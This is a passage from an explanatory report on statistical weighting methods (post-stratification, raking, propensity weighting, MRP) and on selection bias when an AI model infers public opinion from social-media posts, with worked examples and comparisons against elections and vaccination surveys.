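Large weights can make estimates less accurate than leaving the skew uncorrected. Giorgi and colleagues used the words of 6 million Twitter users to predict health and life satisfaction in about 2,000 American counties. Without weights, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the real figures. Weighting by age reduced it to 0.49, which the researchers attributed to sparse groups and errors in the users' estimated ages. After they adjusted the age estimates and merged groups with fewer than 100 people, age weighting neither improved the predictions nor made them noticeably worse. Weighting by income and education also made the predictions worse at first, but with a minimum group size of 50 it raised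 the correlation to 0.67.

These minimums are larger than an assistant's whole sample. The paper also cites an older rule of thumb, which is to merge any group that makes up less than 5% of the sample. In a sample of forty, a group of two is exactly 5%, so it would not be merged.

### Raking

Post-stratifying on several traits at once requires the population size of every combination of traits. Three age groups and two sexes make six combinations, and adding four levels of education and ten regions makes 240. A sample of forty accounts would leave at least 200 of them empty, and population figures may not exist for every combination.

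Raking needs only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. At each step,

new weight = old weight × (population share ÷ current weighted share)

Suppose 30 of the forty accounts belong to men: 22 of the younger group, 7 of the middle group and 1 of the two older people. Half of the population are men. The weighted sample changes as follows:

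| Step | Men | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Match age | 65.2% | 30.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| Match sex | 50.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Match age again | 51.1% | 30.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| Match sex again | 50.0% | 29.8% | 32.9% | 37.3% |

Matching sex disturbs the age match, but by less each time, and after a few more rounds both traits match. Each younger man then has a weight of 0.36 and the one older woman has a weight of 9.8, so she counts as much as 27 younger men. The effective sample size drops from 12 to 11. If 17 of the 21 younger supporters and 4 of the 5 middle-aged ones are men, the estimate falls from 39% to 37%.

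*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as the most common way to weight opinion polls. It is the sensible default when an assistant has data on several traits and a fairly large sample. But it matches only the totals for each trait. The weighted sample may have the right share of women and the right share of people over 55 but still have too few older women, which matters if older women hold distinctive views. Researchers can rake on pairs of traits, as Mercer and colleagues did, if they have the population figures for each pair. Raking may also fail to converge on a set of weights when some groups are empty.

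### Propensity weighting

Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to end up in the sample, and gives the least likely people the largest weights. It needs a reference file, usually a good survey, with a separate record for each person and the same traits as the sample. The analyst puts the two files together and trains a model to predict which one each record came from. If *p* is the predicted probability that a record came from the sample,

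weight = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Combining the forty accounts with a reference survey of 1,000 adults gives the same weights as before, once they are scaled for the survey's size. The survey matches the population, so 300 of its respondents are aged 18–34, 330 are aged 35–54 and 370 are older. The combined file has 328 records for the youngest group, 28 of which are accounts. The group's *p* is 28 ÷ 328, which gives a weight of 300 ÷ 28 = 10.7. The other two weights are 330 ÷ 10 = 33 and 370 ÷ 2 = 185. Dividing all three by 25, because the survey is 25 times the size of the sample, gives 0.43, 1.32 and 7.4.

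Propensity weighting gains nothing when age is the only trait. It becomes useful when there are many traits, or when they combine in ways the analyst has not anticipated, because a model can find the patterns without anyone defining hundreds of groups. It works best with a large sample and a detailed reference survey, but even then the benefit may be small. In Mercer and colleagues' tests on samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people, propensity weighting alone never did better than raking. Propensity weighting followed by raking reduced the average error by a further 0.1 points.

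The sample and the reference file must measure traits in the same way, which is particularly difficult for an assistant. A survey may ask people how closely they follow politics. A model can guess the answer from their posts, but "posts about politics twice a week" and "follows politics fairly closely" are different measurements, and the weights would partly reflect that difference.

### MRP and borrowing from other groups

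With the three age groups above, all of these methods estimate the opinion of everyone over 55 from two accounts. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) also uses the other 38 accounts. A model estimates opinion in each small group by combining the group's own data with information from the rest of the sample, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The analyst then post-stratifies the estimates.

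A simple stand-in shows the effect. Before looking at the older group, assume that it resembles the whole sample, and treat that assumption as if it were ten extra accounts with 65% in favour. Its estimated support is then

(0 + 6.5) ÷ (2 + 10) = 54%

Using this figure in the post-stratification gives 0.30 × 75 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.37 × 54 = 59%. If one of the two older people had been in favour, the group's estimate would be 7.5 ÷ 12 = 62.5%, and the total would be 62%. The two results now differ by 3 points instead of 18.5. (Adding the same ten accounts to all three groups would give 61% and 64%.)

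The estimate is steadier because ten of the twelve older "accounts" are imaginary, and their opinions are an assumption. Someone could as reasonably assume that older people resemble the middle-aged, at 50%, or that support keeps falling by 25 points from one group to the next, which would put them at 25%. With neither older person in favour, the result depends on the choice:

| Assumed support among people over 55 | Estimate for the population |
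|---|---|
| 65%, like the whole sample | 59% |
| 50%, like the 35–54 group | 54% |
| 25%, continuing the trend | 47% |

The assumption changes the estimate by 12 points, four times as much as the older person's actual opinion does. A reader who sees only "59%, estimated with MRP" cannot know this.

#### The full model

A real application has many more groups. *Poststratification*, a guide from the makers of the statistical programming language Stan, gives an example with 4 age groups, 2 sexes, 5 income groups and 50 states. These combine into 2,000 groups, most of which would have few or no people even in a large poll. Adding 5 education levels raises the total to 10,000.

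A regression avoids estimating each group separately. It gives every age group, income group and state its own number, and predicts a person's opinion by adding up the numbers that apply. Without the education levels, this requires 61 numbers instead of 2,000. For a person *i* with a known age, income and state, the guide's model is

Pr(*yᵢ* = 1) = logit⁻¹(α + β[*ageᵢ*] + γ[*incomeᵢ*] + δ[*stateᵢ*])

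Here *yᵢ* is 1 if the person is in favour and 0 if not, and α is the same starting value for everyone. The function logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.6, the number for the person's age group is −0.5, and the numbers for income and state add up to 0.3, then the total is 0.4 and the probability of being in favour is 60%.

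The word "multilevel" refers to a second set of equations, which describe how much the groups differ from each other:

β ~ normal(0, σ_age), γ ~ normal(0, σ_income), δ ~ normal(0, σ_state)

The model treats the age effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of σ_age. It estimates this and the other spreads from the data. The more alike the well-sampled age groups are, the smaller σ_age will be, and the more strongly the model will pull the estimate for a thinly sampled group towards the average.

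The ten imaginary accounts are a rough version of this. For a yes-or-no question, one person's answer has a variance of about 0.25, and a prior carries the weight of about 0.25 ÷ σ² people, where σ is the typical difference between a group and the average. A weight of ten people gives σ = √0.025, or about 16 percentage points, so using ten imaginary accounts assumes that age groups typically differ from the average by about that much. A model with only three age groups has very little evidence for checking this assumption.

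*Introduction to MRP*, a tutorial that uses a sample of 5,000 Americans, explains why this kind of pooling is useful. If a survey reached only ten Hispanic people and none of them agreed with a statement, an ordinary regression would estimate that Hispanic people never agree with it. The multilevel model would estimate that they are moderately less likely to agree than others. For a group with no respondents, it would use the average of the other groups.

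The last step is the post-stratification sum. If *N* is the number of people in the population with a given combination of traits and π is the model's estimate of their support,

population estimate = Σ(*N* × π) ÷ Σ*N*

The sum includes all the combinations, even those with nobody in the sample. To estimate opinion in a single state, the analyst adds up only that state's combinations.

Analysts can improve the estimates for groups with few respondents by adding outside data and assumptions about which groups are alike. A state's last election result is a good guide to its politics even when the survey reached only three people there. In his model of X users, Cerina also assumed that each age group resembles the one next to it and that neighbouring states resemble each other. In the forty-account example, this would favour the 50% assumption over the 65% one. But pooling information across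 groups makes unusual groups look more ordinary than they are. Cerina found that it pulled his estimates for strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states towards the national average.

MRP suits questions about small groups or areas when the sample has a thousand people or more. However, it needs a new model for every question, whereas raking produces one set of weights for all of them. In *Know your population and know your model*, Kennedy and Gelman (2019) doubt that MRP would help much in an experiment with about 50 people, because the results would be either very noisy or heavily dependent on the prior. An assistant that retrieves opinions from forty accounts has the same problem.

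### Where the population figures come from

For a question about the public, most population figures come from a census or a very large government survey. *Introduction to MRP* uses the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to build a table with 12,000 rows. Each row gives the number of people with one combination of state, age, sex, ethnicity and education.

The categories in the sample must match those in the census table. The tutorial's survey let people describe themselves as Middle Eastern, but the census data did not, so those respondents had to be moved to "Other". An assistant should therefore look up the census categories before it asks a model to guess anyone's age. If the oldest census group starts at 55, a label of "50 and over" cannot be matched to it.

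For a question about a platform's users, the assistant can take the population figures from Pew's surveys of who uses X and Reddit. Pew publishes these figures for one trait at a time, which is enough for raking but not for MRP.

Detailed tables are often unavailable even for whole populations. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, explains that statistical agencies limit the tables they publish for small areas to protect privacy, and that censuses rarely record party, one of the strongest predictors of opinion. Researchers may fill the gaps by multiplying the totals as if the traits were unrelated, by raking a detailed survey table until its totals match the census, or by using a survey to predict the missing trait from the ones the census does record. Each method adds assumptions, which the final margin of error usually doesn't reflect.

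Marbach's alternative is to calculate the highest and lowest estimates that the known totals allow. Suppose 37% of a town's adults are 55 or over and 30% are graduates, but nobody has published how many are both. A model estimates support for a proposal as follows:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 70% | 50% |
| 55 and over | 60% | 20% |

Let *x* be the share of adults who are both graduates and 55 or over. Total support is then

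60*x* + 20(0.37 − *x*) + 70(0.30 − *x*) + 50(0.33 + *x*) = 44.9 + 20*x*

The share *x* must be between 0 and 0.30, so support is between 44.9% and 50.9%. If age and education were unrelated, *x* would be 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.11 and support would be 47%.

The range is fairly narrow even though the missing number, *x*, could be almost anything. If education made the same difference at every age, *x* would cancel out and the range would shrink to a single value. Here graduates are 20 points more supportive than non-graduates among the young and 40 points more among the old, so *x* is multiplied by the 20-point difference between those two gaps. With more traits, a computer can find the two limits by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints. Marbach applied it to Swiss referendums and found the ranges narrow enough to tell more supportive areas from less supportive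 ones.

### Choosing the traits that matter

The formula for the effect of heavy posters also gives the effect of correcting for a trait. If the trait has two groups, the estimate changes by

(share of sample − share of population) × difference in opinion

Men make up 75% of the forty-account sample but 50% of the population. If men are 4 points more supportive than women, correcting for sex changes the estimate by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. Suppose also that people who follow politics closely make up 90% of the sample but 40% of the population, and that they are 25 points more supportive than everyone else. Correcting for political interest then changes the estimate by 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points. People who post about politics differ from the public most in their interest in it, so the second case may be closer to what an assistant faces.

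Mercer and colleagues compared more than 30,000 interviews from opt-in online panels with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. Raking on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region reduced it to 7.7, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.3. More elaborate statistical methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points, so the choice of traits mattered far more than the choice of method. The extra traits helped most with questions about political and civic life. They made little difference to questions about families and slightly increased the error on personal finances.

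Past vote is especially useful for weighting because election results provide an exact population figure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reweighted the raw data from several dozen polls taken before the 2024 election. Its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025) found that the unweighted polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points. Weighting by demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although the last average excludes polls that did not record past vote.

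AAPOR also describes the risks of weighting by past vote. People misremember or misreport how they voted, and forcing the sample to match the last electorate makes a poll slower to detect real change. In 2024, people who had not voted in 2020 leaned more Republican than many pollsters expected, and samples that relied on past turnout had too few of them. Some firms were about as accurate without using past vote. An assistant that infers votes from posts adds its own errors to these.

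Political interest is harder to use because no official count of it exists. Pollsters can estimate it from a survey, but people bored by politics may also be less willing to answer surveys, so the target may be too high. The assistant also has to find uninterested people to weight, and they seldom post about a proposal.

The traits to weight by depend on the question. For the plan to close a main street to cars, owning a car and living near the street probably matter more than how someone voted in 2024. The census may record car ownership, but few posters mention it.

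### Doing it all inside one answer

The difficulty in weighting is getting enough people, not doing the arithmetic. A language model that can run code can weight forty records almost instantly, and raking takes only a few more lines of code. Fitting a multilevel model takes longer. Cerina's software ran eight simulations of 5,000 steps each, which is still practical on an ordinary computer.

The table below assumes that an assistant keeps finding accounts in the same proportions as in the example, so each account adds 0.3 to the effective sample size. It also assumes that the model reads 20 posts per account to judge stance and traits, at xAI's price of $5 per thousand posts.

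| Margin of error | Effective sample size | Accounts | Posts | Cost of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±28 points | 12 | 40 | 800 | $4 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 320 | 6,400 | $32 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 1,270 | 25,400 | $127 |

The example search in xAI's documentation, which fetched 44 posts, would cost 22 cents. Even a margin of error of 28 points, which is too wide to be useful, requires 18 times as many posts. A margin of 5 points, wider than that of a good national poll, requires nearly 600 times as many. The costs exclude the searches that find the accounts and the charge for running the model.

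Cerina's final PoSSUM poll before the 2024 election used about 1,050 X accounts, collected over ten days. The model read the last 20 posts of people found through political searches and the last 40 of people found through trending topics, so the histories alone came to between 21,000 and 42,000 posts. X then charged $100 for 10,000 posts, so the histories would have cost $210 to $420. At xAI's current price, they would cost $105 to $210. Fetching 1,050 histories one after another at two seconds each would take 35 minutes, though a developer could run many of the requests at once.

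PoSSUM saved money by using quotas. Before paying for an account's history, the model estimated the owner's traits from the profile and a post or so, and skipped the account if the owner's group was already full. An assistant could do the same and, for example, stop collecting young men after the first dozen. This would make the weights more equal and so raise the effective sample size for a given number of histories. But quotas don't make hard-to-find people easier to find, and Cerina's youngest and oldest groups still had too few people.

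He also prepared the population table in advance. It combined the American Community Survey with a model of how people voted in 2020, based on a separate survey of 60,000 Americans, and he raked it to match known state totals. A developer could build such a table once for each country and let the assistant reuse it, which removes one of the slowest steps.

A platform could go further and run a standing poll. It would choose a few thousand accounts, estimate their traits once, and read their new posts every day. When someone asked what people think about a subject, the assistant would look up the weighted result instead of running a new search. This would work for subjects that many of those people discuss, such as a presidential election. It might not work for a local street closure, because a panel of 5,000 accounts spread across a country might include no more than one resident of the right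 city.

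## The bias that weighting leaves behind

All of these methods assume that, within each group, the people who post think like the people who don't. Raking gave the one older woman in the forty-account sample a weight of 9.8, so her opinion stood in for those of many older women who had never written about the proposal. If she posted because her opinion was unusual, the weight made the error larger.

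Suppose a town has 1,000 young adults, evenly divided over a proposal. If 3% of the supporters and 1% of the opponents post about it, a search will find 15 supporters and 5 opponents, and support will appear to be 75%. All 20 accounts belong to young people, so weighting by age multiplies each by the same number and the estimate stays at 75%. This is selection on opinion, in which people post, or a search finds them, because of the view they hold.

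### Why people post, stay silent or leave

Strength of feeling is the most obvious cause. A shopkeeper who expects to lose customers when the main street closes to cars will write about it, while a neighbour who mildly prefers a quieter street probably won't. If the strong feelings are mostly on one side, that side will be over-represented among men and women of every age.

People also keep quiet when they think they are outnumbered. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the "spiral of silence" in the 1970s, because each person who falls silent makes the other side look larger, which gives the next person more reason to say nothing.

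Others leave the platform. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) examined 206,898 academics' Twitter accounts to see who moved to Bluesky. The subjects people had posted about predicted whether they moved, even after the researchers controlled for demographic traits and past behaviour. The strongest predictors were posts about Twitter itself, affirmative action and artificial intelligence. Weighting the remaining academics by age and sex would not make up for the loss of the people who had most to say on those subjects.

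People also leave online communities for nonpolitical reasons. About a third of American adults have left one, most often because they lost interest (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). These departures also skew the sample, because the people who remain are the ones who still care.

### X, Bluesky and Truth Social

American social networks have partly sorted themselves by party. The figures for X and for Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, come from Pew Research Center's 2026 survey. Those for Bluesky come from Pew's 2025 survey, as reported in the news story *Okay, which of you are still using Facebook?*

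| Platform | Republicans who use it | Democrats who use it |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 19% |
| Truth Social | 7% | 1% |
| Bluesky | 1% | 8% |

*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) classified about 75% of active Bluesky users as left-leaning, based on the news sites they linked to. This measure is crude and leaves out people who rarely share news.

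Republican voters wrote a modest majority of X's posts in 2024, mainly because Democrats were posting less, even though X looks balanced in the table. The journal version of Törnberg's study puts the Democrats' lead among posts in 2020 at about 56 points, up from 45 in the earlier version. It puts the swing to Republicans by 2024 at about 73 points.

An assistant that can infer party could use weights to restore the right proportion of Democrats, but it would still have only the Democrats who chose to keep posting on X. In this invented example, the question is whether social networks should moderate posts more strictly, and many of the Democrats who favor stricter moderation have left X.

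| | Share of population | Support in population | Share of posters | Support among posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Republicans | 50% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 100% | 32% |

Weighting by party raises the estimate from 32% to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35%, which removes 3 of the 18 points of error. The other 15 points (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) come from differences within the parties, which party weights can't correct.

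In Törnberg's data, people within each party who post about politics on X are more interested in politics than those who only visit. Adding posts from Bluesky would recover some of the Democrats who left X, but about four-fifths of each party don't use X, and most of them aren't on Bluesky either.

### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an equation for the exact size of the error. The equation uses two numbers for each person in the population. *G* is the person's opinion, 1 for support and 0 for opposition. *R* is 1 if the sample includes the person and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *R*, written *f*, is the share of the population in the sample.

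1. *R* × *G* is 0 for everyone outside the sample, so average opinion in the sample is avg(*R* × *G*) ÷ *f*.
2. Subtracting average opinion in the population gives error = (avg(*R* × *G*) − *f* × avg(*G*)) ÷ *f*.
3. The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which measures how far they rise and fall together.
4. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. That of *R* is √(*f* × (1 − *f*)), because *R* can only be 0 or 1. Call that of *G* σ.
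5. Dividing by *f* leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between posting and opinion, and σ is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 when people are evenly divided. The equation holds for any sample, however collected, provided the recorded opinions are correct. A model that misreads people's stances adds a separate error.

For the 1,000 young adults, *f* is 0.02 and √(0.98 ÷ 0.02) is 7. The covariance is 0.015 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005, which makes ρ about 0.071. The error is 0.071 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the 25-point difference between 75% and the true 50%.

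Supporters were three times as likely as opponents to post, yet the correlation was only 0.07, which would normally count as negligible. It was so small because almost everyone on both sides posted nothing.

### One million accounts and 154 people

Now suppose an analyst collects the opinions of one million accounts, each belonging to a different American adult, out of a population of 260 million. The public is evenly divided, and the correlation between posting and opinion is only 0.005. Then (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* is 259, and

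error = 0.005 × √259 × 0.5 = 0.04

The analyst will report 54% support. This error occurs when about 4.2 in every 1,000 supporters post, compared with 3.5 in every 1,000 opponents.

Meng also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size = *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × 1 ÷ ρ² = (1 ÷ 259) × 40,000 = 154

Unlike the effective sample size calculated from unequal weights, this one includes bias. A million accounts are worth about 154 randomly chosen people.

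The figure of 0.005 is realistic. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 election survey, meaning they were slightly less likely to take part. By a rough estimate, all the polls of that campaign combined reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With the same correlation, those polls together would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

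The problem persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 people selected to match American adults on traits such as sex and race. Before further weighting, the correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030 among likely voters, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. For estimating Trump's vote, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, although the survey interviewed 88 people in Wyoming and 4,222 in Texas. These state figures include respondents who didn't vote, which accounts for some of the error.

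Weighting alters the equation in two places:

error = ρ_w × √((1 − *f* + CV²) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here ρ_w is the correlation that remains after weighting, and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. When the forty accounts were weighted by age, CV² was 2.3. Weights that uneven multiply the error by about 1.8 if the correlation stays the same, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than 45%.

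### Why more posts don't help

If the analyst reads a random sample of the million accounts, 54% of those sampled will still be in favour on average. Reading more accounts reduces the chance error but not the 4-point bias.

| Accounts read | Usual margin of error | Bias | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | ±14.8 points | 4 points | 34 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4 points | 134 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 points | 4 points | 154 |
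| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 4 points | 154 |

With 1,000 accounts, the analyst would report a range of 51% to 57%, which narrowly misses the true 50%. With a million, the range would be 53.9% to 54.1%, and the estimate would look almost certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

For an assistant that reads 44 posts, chance is a larger source of error than a bias of 4 points. But selection on opinion can cause a much larger bias. Among the 1,000 young adults it caused an error of 25 points, and an estimate from accounts selected that way would be no more accurate than one from four random people, however many accounts were included.

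### Vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely measure this bias because they usually don't know what the whole public thinks. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because American health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

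| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The smallest survey, by Ipsos, did best, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

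All three surveys used weights. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or ethnicity, which explains part of its error. Household Pulse weighted by both, which raised the share of people with no more than a high-school education from 14% of its sample to the correct 39%. It still overestimated vaccination by 14 points, presumably because the less educated people who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than those who did not answer.

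Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and sex, to approximate the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. Recruitment therefore mattered more than weighting. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample does not guarantee accuracy.

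Some of the error may come from misreporting or question wording rather than selection. Respondents may have said they had been vaccinated when they had not. Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently, asking whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and including an answer option for those who had received it themselves.

The pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, to a designed survey of about 2,700 people. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points and the smaller one by 14.

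### What an analyst can still do

An analyst can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has posted. The analyst also needs either an assumption about people who haven't posted or information from outside the sample.

#### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis calculates how different the people who don't post would have to be from those who do to reverse the finding. If supporters are *r* times as likely to post as opponents, the ratio of supporters to opponents among posters is *r* times the true ratio. So if 60% of posters are in favour, the public is evenly divided when *r* is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. If 75% are in favour, *r* has to be 3, and if 90% are, it has to be 9.

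Support of 60% among posters is weak evidence of a majority, because an evenly split population would produce it if supporters were 1.5 times as likely to post as opponents, which is plausible on almost any subject. For an even split to produce a 90% share, one side would have to be nine times as likely to post. That is less plausible unless only one side has a reason to post, as with complaints about a new fee.

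The same test works in percentage points. Posters are a tiny share of the public, so 60% support among them doesn't mean majority support among the public if people who don't post are just over 10 points less supportive. The Facebook vaccination survey was off by more than that.

Analysts should not apply a correlation ρ from a large survey, such as 0.005, to a small search. For 44 accounts out of 260 million adults, Meng's equation would then give an impossible error of about 600 percentage points. The size of ρ depends on *f*, so the ratio *r* is easier to reuse in another sample.

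Manski bounds require no assumption about people who stay silent, but Chooi cites work by Dominitz and Manski in which using these bounds raised a poll's error from about 3 points to about 49.

#### Calibration to a known answer

An analyst who knows the true answer to a related question can use it to measure the selection and correct for it. Suppose 60% of the accounts an assistant retrieves favour closing the main street. The same accounts also posted about last year's referendum on a cycle lane, and 70% of them supported the lane, which won 60% of the vote. The ratio of supporters to opponents was 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 among the accounts and 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 among voters, so *r* was 2.33 ÷ 1.5 = 1.56. For the street closure, the ratio among the accounts is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. Dividing it by 1.56 gives 0.96, which corresponds to 49% support.

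Chooi used the 2016 election in much the same way to correct the 2024 survey. The typical error in state estimates of Trump's vote share fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that the bias may be different next time. Cerina and Duch's model of Twitter users also includes a statistical correction for selection.

The benchmark has to be closely related to the question. People who post about cycle lanes may well post about a street closure for the same reasons, but a presidential vote is a poor predictor of who complains about parking. Bradley and colleagues note that AP-NORC, another American survey, began weighting its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count in June 2021. This makes its vaccination figure match the official count, but improves its other results only to the extent that they correlate with vaccination.

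#### A small random survey

A random survey of a few hundred people can do more than another million posts. Suppose one of 400 adults finds 49% support, while the million accounts show 54%. Pooling everyone as equals gives 54.0%, because the survey's 400 people barely count. Weighting each source by its effective sample size gives

(400 × 49 + 154 × 54) ÷ 554 = 50.4%

Calculating the 154 requires an estimate of the bias. The survey can help provide one if respondents report both what they think about the subject and whether they have posted about it. The posts can then supply what a short survey lacks, such as the reasons people give for their opinions.

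### Whether trends survive the bias

A biased estimate may still measure change accurately if the bias stays constant. If posts overstate support by 10 points in both March and June, subtracting one estimate from the other removes the error. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped to run the Facebook survey, defend it on these grounds in *Big data, big problems* (2021). The survey's purpose was to spot sudden local rises in illness, not to estimate national totals. In every state, its vaccination figures rose broadly in step with the official ones.

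They also object to judging a survey by a single effective sample size. To rank the states by vaccination as accurately as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021, researchers would have needed a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. Posts might similarly show which of two proposals is more popular while overstating support for both, if selection is about equally strong for each.

Bradley and colleagues reply that the Facebook survey got the trend wrong too, because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the error can grow this way even if nobody becomes more or less likely to respond. In their model, half of the population is keen on vaccination and twice as likely to be vaccinated as everyone else. The keen group is also four times as likely to answer the survey, so it makes up 80% of the sample.

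| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, keen half | 20% | 80% |
| Vaccinated, other half | 10% | 40% |
| True rate | 15% | 60% |
| Survey estimate | 18% | 72% |
| Error | 3 points | 12 points |

The survey gets the direction and timing of the change right, but reports a rise of 54 points instead of 45. Its error can therefore change even when people's response habits stay the same.

Habits also change on social platforms. The 73-point swing in Törnberg's data occurred between two elections in which the national popular vote moved by about 6 points. Anyone who inferred public opinion from the politics of X's posters would have overstated the change about twelvefold. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) links a surge of activity on Bluesky to Brazil's ban on X and to the departure of users from X after the American election of November 2024, so a Bluesky trend that spans either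 event reflects different groups of people before and after it.

The direction of a bias can also change. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it. These were separate surveys, so differences in their methods may explain some of the reversal.

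Trends are most trustworthy over a few days or weeks in which the platform, its rules and the search tool stay the same and no major event brings in new posters. But people most often ask how opinion has moved after a major event. An analyst can follow the same accounts before and after the event to tell people who changed their minds from new posters, but this won't show how opinions changed among people who stopped posting.

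## How corrected estimates have compared with elections and surveys

Elections are the best test of a corrected estimate, since officials count the votes. But the previous election's result often predicts the next one well, so a corrected estimate needs to be more accurate than both that earlier result and the uncorrected sample.

### Counting tweets

Before the German election of September 2009, Tumasjan and colleagues collected about 100,000 tweets that named the main parties. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), they reported that the parties' shares of the mentions differed from their shares of the vote by no more than 2 percentage points on average. They did not correct for who had written the tweets.

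Other researchers soon pointed out that this result depended on which parties Tumasjan and colleagues had counted. The Pirate Party, which was popular with young internet users, had more mentions than any other party but won only 2% of the vote. In 2012 the computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed similar papers and found none that had published its prediction before the vote. The researchers could therefore choose search terms, dates and counting rules after they knew the result. They had also ignored demographics, and few had compared their method with a simple rule such as "the incumbent wins".

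Comparisons with surveys have a similar weakness. Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016) found in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* that the mood of suitably filtered tweets correlated with American consumer confidence and anticipated Barack Obama's approval rating by three months. A correlation shows that two measures rise and fall together, but either could still be too high or too low. Trying many filters and time lags also makes a chance correlation more likely.

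*Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) reports that opinion on Twitter closely agreed with the New York Times average of national polls during the 2016 presidential campaign. Both had Hillary Clinton ahead, and she won the popular vote but lost the election. Most of the movement on Twitter came from Clinton's supporters becoming more or less active. Her share could therefore rise because her supporters were posting more, even if nobody had changed their mind.

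### The Xbox poll

Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman were the first to convincingly correct a very skewed online sample. In the autumn of 2012, they asked Xbox users how they would vote in the American presidential election. About 346,000 people gave 750,000 interviews over 45 days. About 93% of the participants were men, and 65% were under 30. The uncorrected answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

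The researchers applied MRP using sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and took group sizes from exit polls. The corrected estimate came within about a point of Obama's share of the vote. *High frequency polling*, a paper by members of the same team, notes that statisticians had mainly valued MRP for making estimates steadier, but here it also removed a large bias.

The Xbox team had two advantages over an assistant that reads posts. Its sample was so large that the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000. The users also stated their own traits and voting intentions, so the team didn't have to infer them.

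### Polling posters in 2020

In March 2026, Cerina and Duch published a test of the method in *Royal Society Open Science*, using posts from the 2020 American election. They collected 3 million tweets by 492,539 people who had mentioned Biden or Trump. They used GPT-3.5 to label a sample of 4,459 accounts, based on ten tweets from each.

The sample leaned heavily towards Biden. In Cerina and Duch's comparison of the model with human raters, the model classed 2,134 accounts as Biden voters and 1,009 as Trump voters. That gives Biden 68% of the two-candidate total, compared with 52% in the election.

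MRP could not remove all of this, because Biden's supporters were over-represented within demographic groups too. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction for selection on opinion. It compares each side's chance of entering the sample:

offset = log( (supporters in sample ÷ supporters in population) ÷ (opponents in sample ÷ opponents in population) )

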